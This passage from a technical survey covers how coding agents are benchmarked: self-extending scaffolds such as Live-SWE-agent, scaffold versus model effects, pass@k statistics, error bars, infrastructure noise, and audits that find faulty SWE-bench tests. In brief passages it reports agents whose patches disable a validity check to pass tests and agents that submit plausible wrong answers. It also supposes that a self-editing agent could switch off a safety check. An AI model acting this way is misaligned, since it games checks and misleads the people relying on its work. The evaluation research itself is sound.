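Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Live-SWE-agent*, started from mini-SWE-agent and let the model add to the interface while it worked. They changed only the text the model receives. The opening instructions explain how to write a tool, which is a script the model can run. After every step, the scaffold prompts the model to review its work and decide whether a new tool would help.

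Some of the resulting tools resemble the ones Yang and colleagues had designed by hand. One searches the code, skips irrelevant folders and shows at most 20 matches. Another edits files and warns if the text to be replaced is missing, whereas `sed`, a standard shell command for editing text, reports success. The shell was evidently still awkward for models in 2025, but a strong model could write the missing interface itself. It could also write tools that no general-purpose scaffold would include, such as a reader for MARC, a file format for library catalogues.

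Xia and colleagues compared Live-SWE-agent with mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Live-SWE-agent | Gain in points | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 59.8% | 63.0% | 3.2 | $0.04 → $0.05 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% | 3.4 | $0.28 → $0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.6% | 75.4% | 4.8 | $0.56 → $0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% | 3.2 | $0.46 → $0.48 |

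With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Live-SWE-agent scored 45.8% on the public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, and SWE-agent scored 43.6%. The gains are small and come from single runs, and Xia and colleagues took the comparison scores from published results instead of running both agents side by side. But all four models in the table scored higher with Live-SWE-agent, so chance is a less likely explanation.

An ablation on a sample of 50 tasks showed a gain of 14 points, much larger than the 4.8-point gain on all 500. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 62% of the sample without making tools, 64% when only the opening instructions mentioned them, and 76% with the message after every step. The message raised the average number of tools per task only from 2.9 to 3.3. Some of its benefit may have come from making the model review its work, but the ablation did not test the message without the tools.

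Weaker models could not always use this freedom. On the same 50 tasks, GPT-5-Nano solved 44% with the plain shell and 14% as Live-SWE-agent, where it tried to extend its own scaffold. It misunderstood the purpose of the tools and often got stuck in a loop. This suggests that skill at repairing other people's code does not always carry over to changing an agent's own code.

Live-SWE-agent discards its tools at the end of each task, so a bad tool can spoil only that task. The Darwin Gödel Machine instead keeps its changes across generations.

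### The same model in different scaffolds

Published comparisons differ widely on how much the scaffold matters. Liu and Han mention a study by Zheng, Han and colleagues in which five scaffolds with the same model differed by 27.4 points. But one of the five scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one, so a large gap between scaffolds can reflect how well each is connected to the benchmark.

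Liu and Han's main experiment tested seven models in three scaffolds: Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. They also repeated runs with the same model and scaffold to measure how much the results varied by chance. On the 45 hard tasks, rerunning changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same as changing the scaffold, while changing the model changed 26%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, the average scores of Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent over four models differed by only 0.2 points, even though Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step and mini-SWE-agent sends about 800.

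Some combinations of model and scaffold did show large differences, and the best scaffold for one model can be the worst for another. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds on the larger set, probably partly because it did not ask the model to continue when a reply reached the length limit. This ended 34 attempts, 33 of which failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent.

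Other recent comparisons fit this pattern. The model's own technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), gives DeepSWE benchmark scores from 65.5% to 74.2% across eight scaffolds. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested four models on 58 series of coding requests, where each request starts from the repository left by the previous one. None of three more elaborate scaffolds improved any model's success rate over mini-SWE-agent. However, GLM-5.3-Flash broke existing behaviour in 36% to 62% of the series with those scaffolds, compared with 26% with mini-SWE-agent, so changing the scaffold can cause damage that success rates don't show.

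The scaffold often affects cost more than the score. In Liu and Han's tests with GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, with no detectable gain in solved tasks. Simple scaffolds aren't always cheap either. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens of the three scaffolds and took 141 steps per task, compared with 104 for Claude Code.

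Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found an even larger gap on 50 command-line tasks, where OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, another open-source scaffold. Some of this gap may come from how the scaffolds count tokens. Success rates differed by at most eight points. When Goose could not solve a task, it usually stopped, while a third scaffold, OpenHands-SDK, more often submitted a plausible but wrong answer. Both failures count the same in a resolve rate, but the second is more dangerous to someone relying on the agent.

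### Separating the two statistically

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, estimated the contributions of models and scaffolds from 166 public runs on SWE-bench Verified. In simplified notation, his model is

log-odds of solving a task = m + s + p − d.

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Here m is the model's contribution, s is the scaffold's, and d is the task's difficulty. The term p covers anything specific to one pairing of model and scaffold, including chance variation between runs. Bulut then calculated how much of the variation in the agents' ability came from each of m, s and p.

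| Runs | Model | Scaffold | Pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 35 overlapping runs | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 | 88% | 8% | 4% |

The first row is unreliable because 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold. If a model and a scaffold appear only together, their effects on the score cannot be separated. The second row includes only models that appear in at least two scaffolds and scaffolds that have at least two models. That leaves few runs, and the plausible range for the scaffold's share is wide, from 2% to 39%. Models and scaffolds overlap more in the Terminal-Bench data, where the range is 4% to 14%.

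These shares also depend on which models are in the data. The SWE-bench runs date from October 2023 to September 2026, and models improved so much over that period that the model was bound to explain much of the variation. Between two leading models from the same month, the scaffold could easily explain more of the difference. The teams that submitted the runs also chose their models and scaffolds together, so the runs are not a controlled experiment.

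### What a leaderboard entry measures

Scores for complete agents help someone choose an agent, but they do not show which model is better when the scaffolds also differ. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro, reports 97.5% for Kimi K3 in mini-SWE-agent and 96.9% for GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex. The gap is four tasks out of 642, and on a subset of 51 hard tasks GPT-6 Astra leads by one task. The models also ran at different reasoning settings. These scores do not show whether Kimi K3 would still be ahead if both models used the same scaffold.

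A common scaffold removes this problem. SWE-bench's developers originally wanted to compare models, so they added a separate leaderboard on which every model runs in mini-SWE-agent. The software developer Simon Willison points out that such a leaderboard does not measure the quality of the scaffolds that developers have built for their own models.

A common scaffold may also understate what a model can do. Every model on DeepSWE's leaderboard runs in mini-SWE-agent and edits files through the shell. GPT and Claude models normally use different editing tools made for them, and clawdbytes (2026), a news digest, reports that DeepSWE's maker, Datacurve, acknowledges that the shell could limit their performance. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a compromise, a simple common scaffold with a shell and both kinds of editing tool. A common scaffold can still limit every model's performance.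 When Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026, scores rose significantly, and it had to retest key models.

The disadvantage appears to be small for the strongest models. In Liu and Han's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 scored about two points higher in Claude Code than in mini-SWE-agent on 391 tasks, and no higher on the 45 hard ones. The disadvantage can be much larger for a model trained on trajectories from a single scaffold. According to Liu and Han, *DCAS* (2026) found that such models lost up to 29 points in a different scaffold, while the same kinds of model without that training varied far less.

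Evidence from human developers suggests that an agent that edits its own scaffold would make modest gains. Liu and Han cite a study by Ben Sghaier and colleagues in which 35 successive releases of one scaffold, tested with a fixed model, brought no significant improvement and nearly doubled token use. An edit that helps may help only one model, so developers would have to retest it whenever they replaced the model.

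## How test results become a score, and how precise the score is

Changing the scaffold often moves a score by only two or three points. Whether that difference is meaningful depends on how the grader turns test results into a score and how much the score would vary across repeated measurements.

### All tests or nothing

A formula captures SWE-bench's grading rule. If Fᵢ is the set of fail-to-pass tests for task i and Pᵢ is the set of pass-to-pass tests, the result of an attempt is

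rᵢ = 1 if the patch applies and every test in Fᵢ and Pᵢ passes; otherwise rᵢ = 0.

The resolve rate over m tasks is the average of these results:

R = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ) / m.

Under Jimenez and colleagues' rules, the grader tries to repair the formatting of a patch that doesn't apply. It counts a test that is missing from the output as failed, so a patch gains nothing by crashing the test run. It ignores tests that fail even with the reference patch.

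A patch that fixes the bug but breaks one of 51 older tests scores zero, the same as an empty patch. This scoring suits someone who wants a finished repair. It is less helpful to a developer adjusting a scaffold, because an edit that brings the agent much closer to a solution on many tasks may leave R unchanged.

Weighted criteria, such as those in ExpertCrowd-SWE, give credit for partial progress, but the score then depends partly on the author's choice of weights and must-pass conditions, which people can reasonably dispute. For FrontierCode, Cognition reports both a weighted score and a pass rate, the share of solutions that meet every blocking criterion.

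### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Language models choose their words partly at random, so an agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k ("pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k because a company needs its agent to handle every customer correctly.

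If an agent solves a task with probability p, and its attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

An agent that succeeds 80% of the time fails three times in a row with probability 0.2³ = 0.008, so its pass@3 is 99.2%. It succeeds three times in a row with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, so its pass^3 is 51.2%. Its pass@10 is almost 100%, and its pass^10 is 10.7%.

If a user can check answers, they can run the agent several times and keep a patch that works, so pass@k is the relevant measure. In unattended use nobody catches the failures, so pass^k is more informative. Anthropic gives similar advice. Claude Opus 5.5's results on ExpertCrowd-SWE are better suited to users who can check answers, and GPT-6 Astra's more consistent results are better suited to unattended use. But pass@k assumes perfect checking. Benchmarks use hidden tests to identify the successful attempt,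 whereas users have to rely on their own tests and judgement.

An agent that edits its own scaffold without review is an extreme case of unattended use, because a faulty edit affects all its later work. If each edit independently had an 80% chance of being sound, all ten edits in a series would be sound only 10.7% of the time.

In practice p is unknown, and developers have to estimate both measures from a limited number of runs. If s of n attempts succeed, the standard estimates for the task are

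pass@k: 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k: C(s, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With eight successes in ten attempts, for example, there are 120 possible groups of three attempts. In 56 of these groups all three succeed, so the estimate of pass^3 is 46.7%. There are only two failures, so every group contains a success and the estimate of pass@3 is 100%.

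*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) shows that putting the observed success rate straight into the formula pᵏ will, on average, make pass^k too high and pass@k too low. For an agent whose true success rate is 80%, this shortcut with ten attempts gives an average pass^3 of 54.9% instead of the correct 51.2%. The standard estimates are right on average, although any single one can be far from the true value.

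For a whole benchmark, the calculation has to be done for each task before averaging, because agents with the same resolve rate can differ in pass@3 and pass^3. For example, two agents could both have a resolve rate of 50%. If one solves half the tasks every time and the rest never, its pass@3 and pass^3 are both 50%. If the other has an even chance on every task, its pass@3 is 87.5% and its pass^3 is 12.5%.

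Real agents fall in between. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. With a simple scaffold, the model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks on an average run, 76.2% at least once in five attempts, and 49.1% on all five. If its chance of success had been 63.5% on every task, the last two figures would have been 99.4% and 10.3%. Devstral-2 evidently solves some tasks almost every time and others almost never, so retrying helps much less than it would if every task were equally hard for it.

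An agent's score can also stay stable while the tasks it solves change from run to run. When Yang and colleagues ran SWE-agent six times on SWE-bench Lite, it scored between 17.3% and 18.7% on every run, but it solved 32.7% of the tasks in at least one run.

### The error from having few tasks

A benchmark contains only a sample of the tasks that an agent might face. The standard error measures how much a score typically varies from one such sample to another. For a single run on m independent tasks, it is approximately

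SE = √(R(1 − R) / m).

For a score of 80% on 500 tasks, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 76.5% to 83.5%.

Scores on smaller benchmarks are much less precise. On the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.1, a score of 67% can have a standard error of up to 5.8 points. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) includes results for five models on 60 Go programming tasks. GLM-4.7 came first with 17.2% and Gemini last with 11.7%, but the interval for GLM-4.7 runs from 8.7% to 25.8%, which includes Gemini's score.

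Even these figures can be too optimistic, because the formula treats tasks as independent. Django supplies 850 of the 2,294 tasks in SWE-bench, and a model that knows Django well is likely to do better on many of them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives formulas for clustered standard errors, which account for related tasks.

Running the agent more often removes only part of the error. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two parts. In slightly simplified notation, with n runs on each of m tasks,

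SE² = (v + q/n) / m.

Here v is the variance across tasks of p, the agent's chance of success on a task, and q is the average across tasks of p(1 − p), the variance between runs of the same task. More runs per task shrink only q/n, while more tasks shrink both terms.

Suppose again that an agent scores 80% on 500 tasks. If it always solves the same 400 tasks and never the other 100, q is zero and the standard error stays at 1.8 points no matter how many runs are averaged. If it has an 80% chance of solving each task, v is zero and averaging ten runs reduces the standard error to 0.6 points.

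Milletarì and Kundu also simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each to show the effect of overlooking this distinction. The correct standard error was 7.3 points, but treating the 400 results as 400 separate tasks gave 2.5. Vrdoljak and colleagues similarly found that the choice of ExpertCrowd-SWE's 100 tasks made the models' scores uncertain by 3.3 to 5.5 points either way, and variation between runs by only 0.4 to 1.9.

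Enough runs can show which of two agents does better on these particular tasks. For a wider comparison, testing both agents on the same tasks removes much of the error, because a hard task lowers both scores. Suppose that, on 500 tasks, a new version of an agent solves 15 that the old one failed and fails five that the old one solved. The gain is 2.0 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.9 points. If each version were tested on a separate sample of 500 tasks and scored near 80%, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.5 points.

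In ExpertCrowd-SWE, for example, the intervals around the scores of Claude Fable 5.1 (46.5%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (40.0%) overlap, but the task-by-task comparison puts Fable's lead between 1.6 and 10.5 points.

Developers of self-modifying agents can compare versions in this way because they normally test old and new versions on the same tasks. Keeping the best of many versions adds another source of error, because the highest score is partly due to luck.

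### How much scores vary from run to run

Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 trajectories from three models in two scaffolds. They tested each combination at two settings of temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. An agent's best and worst scores over ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Each of Live-SWE-agent's single-run gains of 3.2 to 4.8 points, on its own, falls within that range.

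Setting the temperature to zero should make a model always choose the most likely next token, but it did not make the scores repeatable. Rounding still varies slightly, for example with how the computer groups requests, and these small differences can change which token the model chooses. On one Django task, two runs of the model Qwen3-32B were identical for 93 tokens. Then the model planned to "search" for a class in one run and to "check" the source code in the other. In the first run, the agent searched a single file and later inserted the new method in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole folder and solved the task.

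The typical standard deviation between runs, σ, was 1.5 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement of Δ points at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs roughly

n = 16 (σ/Δ)²

runs of each agent. For a two-point improvement, that is nine runs, and for a one-point improvement, 36. On SWE-bench Verified, 36 runs of two agents means 36,000 attempts, which is a lot of work to confirm one small edit. These figures cover only the noise between runs on a fixed set of tasks. The three models are also weaker than current ones, whose noise may differ.

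### Memory limits and missing tasks

The computers that run a benchmark can also affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that scores from the company's own runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system treated this amount as a strict limit and shut down any container that exceeded it, even momentarily. The leaderboard's system allowed containers to exceed it briefly.

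The engineers then tested one Claude model under six resource limits, from strict enforcement to no cap, with the same scaffold and tasks. Infrastructure errors caused 5.8% of attempts to fail under the strict limit, 2.1% at three times the recommended resources, and 0.5% with no cap. Up to the threefold limit, the success rate hardly changed, because most attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Above that limit, it rose by almost four percentage points. The difference between the strictest and loosest settings was six percentage points.

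With more resources, agents could use new strategies. One task involves fitting a statistical model, and some agents start by installing a large set of Python libraries. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory before they have written any of the solution. Other agents write the mathematics from scratch, which needs far less memory. A strict limit therefore favours agents that use fewer resources, so the score partly measures resource use.

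The effect on SWE-bench was smaller. Scores on 227 tasks rose by 1.54 points with five times the usual memory. Anthropic recommends doubting any leaderboard gap below three points until the setups are known to match. Its engineers also noticed that scores seemed to vary with the time of day, perhaps because the model responded more slowly when traffic was heavy, but they did not measure this.

Infrastructure problems sometimes remove tasks from a benchmark run. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models. If an agent scored 80% on those 477 tasks, its score on all 500 could be from 76.3% to 80.9%, depending on how it did on the other 23.

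### Consistency and robustness

A benchmark normally gives an agent one fixed wording of each task in an environment that works as expected. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when those conditions vary. Borrowing ideas from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, it proposed twelve measures in four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Predictability means the agent's stated confidence matches its results, and safety means it breaks few rules and does little harm when it breaks one.

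One measure, outcome consistency, is the average over tasks of

(2p − 1)²,

where p is the agent's observed success rate on a task. It equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time scores only 0.36. Since reliable failure also earns full marks, this measure is only useful alongside the success rate.

Robustness compares the success rate under changed conditions with the success rate under normal conditions. If an agent's success rate drops from 80% to 72% when someone rewords its instructions, its robustness to prompts is 72/80 = 0.9. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and also tried five rewordings. In other tests, they made tools fail at random 20% of the time, or changed details such as date formats and the names of tool inputs.

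All 15 models tested, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, had low consistency across repeated runs. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models coped well with tool failures and changed formats. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning caused more trouble, though how much varied greatly between models. Over the whole period, overall reliability improved much less than accuracy.

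Rabanser and colleagues used 165 general-assistant tasks from GAIA and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They used no coding benchmark and only one scaffold for each set of tasks, so the results may not carry over to repairing software. The sensitivity to wording is still a reason for caution about agents that rewrite their own prompts, because a rewrite that looks harmless could change how well the agent works.

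Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would have an excellent average. They also argue that agents with more autonomy should have to be more reliable. A coding assistant that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks can be useful if a person reviews its work, but the same failure rate may be unacceptable if nobody does.

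### What goes into the Artificial Analysis index

The Coding Agent Index of Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into one number. Version 2.1, from November 2026, is the plain average of three scores:

| Component | Tasks | What its score means |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode-AA 2.0 | 132 | Average score, with zero for any solution that fails a blocking criterion |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 66 | Share of attempts that pass the tests |
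| SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA | 124 | Share of answers that meet every criterion |

In the last component, agents answer questions about how a repository's code works. A language model judges each answer, voting five times on every criterion, and the agent fails if it has changed any of the repository's tracked files. Agents attempt each of the 322 tasks three times. An attempt scores zero if it ends in an error, runs out of time or stops because the model refuses the task on safety grounds, so a low score does not always reflect poor programming.

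Because the three components have equal weight, one Terminal-Bench task counts twice as much as one FrontierCode task. Solving one more Terminal-Bench task on all three attempts adds half a point to the index. If the tasks are independent samples, the standard error of the index is at most 2.9 points. The index has gone through eight versions since May 2026. The tasks or grading of every original component have changed, so scores from different versions are not comparable.

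Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* page shows cost and time per task next to the index. Cost is what the model's provider would charge at its per-token prices, including discounts for recently processed text. It excludes subscriptions, infrastructure and the time people spend supervising the agent. Time covers only the agent's running time, not setup or grading.

These figures matter because an agent can often score higher by using more computation. If one agent costs a fifth as much as another, a user who can check the results could run it five times for the same price. Devstral-2's results suggest that the extra runs would help only up to a point, since retries rarely succeed on tasks the agent almost never solves. Cost is just as important in judging a self-modification. An edit that adds two points but doubles the number of tokens may have made the agent more expensive without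 making it more capable.

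## When the tests reject correct patches or accept wrong ones

Error bars show how much a score might vary, assuming every patch is graded correctly, but tests can reject a correct patch or accept a wrong one. Extra runs don't fix these errors, because a faulty test usually gives the same result each time.

The two errors push the score in opposite directions. Let t be the share of attempts that truly solve the task, a the share of correct patches that the grader rejects, and b the share of wrong patches that it accepts. The resolve rate is then

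R = t(1 − a) + (1 − t)b.

If t is 60%, a is 10% and b is 15%, then R = 0.54 + 0.06 = 60%. The score equals t even though the grader gives the wrong verdict on 12% of the patches. Those errors matter to anyone who acts on individual verdicts, for example by merging the patches that pass.

Tests from a pull request are prone to both errors because their author had already written the repair and only wanted to check it. The tests could call functions that the repair added, and the author had no reason to allow for other solutions or to test for mistakes that only those would contain. In its July 2026 article, OpenAI adds that pull requests often result from long discussions between contributors and maintainers, so the issue, the merged code and the tests don't always match.

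### Requirements missing from the issue

Pylint, a program that checks Python code, includes pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes. In one SWE-bench Verified issue, a user asks for pyreverse to use type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. For `a: str = None`, the user would like the diagram to show something like `a : String`.

The reference patch adds a helper function called `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions that name, but the new tests import the function:

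```
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

If an agent gives its own helper a different name, Python stops at this line with an import error and runs none of the tests in the file, so the agent fails even if its diagrams are correct.

A task from SymPy, the algebra library, has a different fault. Its tests cover three issues, but the agent sees the text of only one. That issue concerns `nthroot_mod`, a function that finds values of x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. It reports that the function misses x = 0 when p divides a. For example, with n = 5, a = 289 and p = 17, zero is a solution because 289 is 17². The original pull request also fixed the other two issues, and its notes mention support for values of p that aren't prime. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the bug described but failed the tests for the other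 two issues.

OpenAI first called the pylint tests "narrow" and the SymPy tests "wide", and later renamed these categories "overly strict tests" and "underspecified prompts". The later names make it clearer what needs repair. For example, the SymPy tests are reasonable, and the task would be fair if the agent's instructions included the two missing issues.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Both examples come from OpenAI's February 2026 audit, which covered 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

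| Fault | Share of the 138 audited tasks | Number of tasks | Share of all 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow | 35.5% | 49 | 9.8% |
| Tests too wide | 18.8% | 26 | 5.2% |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 | 1.4% |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 | 16.4% |

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model kept failing, and faulty tests are one reason for failing. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark, which is a minimum because the audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks. Those could well include tests that are too weak, since a weak test makes a task easier to pass and so less likely to be among the 138 audited.

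If no agent could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the best published score at the time, 80.9%. But an agent might pass a faulty task by guessing the name `get_annotation` or remembering it from training. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible.

Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch AI runs only the 484 tasks that it could validate on its own computers, but the 16 tasks it leaves out can include at most a fifth of the 82.

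### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, and five months later it published a similar audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter checked the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Those tasks then went through two separate reviews.

In one review, agents investigated each task several times inside its repository, where they could run the tests and look for conventions that might settle an unclear instruction. A researcher then made the final decision, and this process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. In the other review, five software engineers judged each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation as a result.

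The reviews differed most over tests that an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Both figures may be too low, because neither review looked at the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

A contributor to the LessWrong forum discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* independently audited the whole benchmark and judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. This is lower than OpenAI's estimate, but it excludes tasks that are too easy to pass. The contributor reported the problem to the benchmark's repository and received no reply.

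Models had already scored higher than these faults should have allowed. Excluding the 4.1% of tasks with weak tests, the agents' review found faults in about 23% of tasks, mostly unstated requirements. An agent that failed all of those could score at most 77%, but the best score was 80.3%, so at least some passes must have come from tasks where following the instructions was not enough. Models could have passed some of these by reading the repository carefully and others by recalling memorised answers.

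Dan and colleagues have since published their repaired version of the benchmark, on which the leading agents solve about 97% of the tasks. Some of that rise may come from stronger models, but it suggests that flaws in the original benchmark caused many of the remaining failures.

### Wrong patches that pass

To find wrong patches that the tests had accepted, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, had a language model write extra tests for SWE-bench tasks. They ran each new test on both the reference patch and the agents' patches that had passed the original tests. When the results differed, two of the researchers examined the patches and the test to decide whether the original tests had missed something.

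One example comes from Seaborn, a charting library. Its `PolyFit` function fits a curve to pairs of x and y values, and to resolve the issue, a patch must make it handle missing values. The original test uses data where both columns have gaps. An IBM agent's patch removes the gaps from each column separately and raises an error if the columns then have different lengths. It passes the original test but fails when only x has a gap, because removing the gap leaves x shorter than y.

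Yu and colleagues found weak tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for those tasks, and 92 of those patches failed stronger tests.

They also found a bug in how the grader reads test logs. If the entry for a test ran over two lines, the grader could record the second line as the test's name. In one Django task, it recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as a test. Fixing the bug changed the recorded lists of tests for 271 of the 500 tasks and exposed 79 more wrong passes, a few of which the extra tests had also caught. In total, 169 patches from 45 agents had passed wrongly. That is fewer than four per agent, or about 0.75 points off the average score.

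Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, found a larger effect. They noticed that SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so the pass-to-pass tests miss any damage that the project's other test files would reveal. When they ran all the project's tests on three agents' passing patches, 7.8% failed, and the agents' scores fell by an average of 4.5 points.

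Next, they used a language model to write tests that either the reference patch or the agent's patch would pass, but not both. They found such a test for 29.6% of the passing patches. A difference in behaviour doesn't prove that the agent was wrong, so they examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and four correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51 because the issue didn't specify which behaviour was right. Extrapolating from the sample, they estimated that 11% of all passing patches were wrong, and that counting them as correct had raised the scores by about six points.

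| Agent | Published score | Score after running all the project's tests | Score without any patch that behaves differently from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 62.2% | 57.0% | 44.0% |
| LearnByInteract | 60.2% | 55.6% | 40.8% |
| OpenHands | 53.0% | 49.2% | 38.6% |

The last column is too strict because it counts every undecided patch as wrong. The middle column is more reliable because the patches it counts as wrong failed tests that the projects' own developers wrote.

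Half of the 22 wrong patches fixed the reported bug but broke something else. SymPy, for example, checks that a point in the plane has no imaginary coordinates, but with automatic evaluation turned off, the check also rejected ordinary points. CodeStory's agent fixed the bug by skipping the check whenever evaluation was off, which also allowed points with imaginary coordinates. No test in the benchmark covered that case. An agent editing its own scaffold could similarly switch off a safety check because it kept raising false alarms.

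Gaps in the grader also affect which behaviors a benchmark rewards. For example, suppose a scaffold edit after the Django username task made System A run the existing tests, as System B did. System A would use more tokens, but its score would rise only if those tests caught damage that the grader also checks for.

### What maintainers would merge

A project's maintainers can notice problems that neither set of tests covers. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the AI evaluation organisation METR asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review patches as they would ordinary pull requests ("PRs"). They reviewed 296 patches by five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

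The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged years earlier. They accepted only 68% of them, so a rejection doesn't always mean a patch is bad. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, if maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of tasks, its adjusted rate is 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' rates averaged 24 points below the test scores, and roughly half of the passing patches would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The adjustment is imprecise because, with only 47 human patches, the 68% could be off by about 13 points either way.

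Some of the patches that maintainers rejected didn't fix the issue or broke other code, so the grader was clearly wrong to accept them. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests were never meant to detect. Claude 4 Opus's patches were hardly more acceptable to maintainers than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of its failures were only failures of code quality.

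METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt and no chance to respond to a reviewer, whereas human contributors usually revise their work. The review was lenient in that METR removed leftover debugging files and told the maintainers not to expect new tests. It was also artificial in that the issues were old and the maintainers couldn't run the usual automated checks. The models are at least a year old, and newer ones may do better.

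The study also looked for correct patches that the tests rejected, the error that OpenAI emphasised. The maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. This result is not directly comparable with the audit of SWE-bench Verified, because OpenAI counted tasks whose tests could reject a correct patch, while METR counted correct patches that the tests did reject. Unfair tests make no difference when the agent's patch is wrong and would fail anyway. OpenAI's tasks were also chosen for being hard to pass, and neither pylint nor SymPy was in METR's sample. One issue in 27 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to 19%.

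### Most of the tests, few of the assignments

On larger tasks, agents can pass most of the tests yet finish few of the tasks. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) places agents in a simulated software company with 26 colleagues. Each of the 101 assignments starts with a short briefing, and the agent has to collect the remaining requirements from colleagues and company records. The two leading models passed about 63% of the fail-to-pass tests but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments.

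According to KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (2026), an article on a German technology site, an assignment counts as complete only if every test passes. GPT-6 Astra completed eight assignments and Claude Opus 5.5 completed seven. The average reference solution adds nearly 3,000 lines of code, so far more can go wrong than in an original SWE-bench task.

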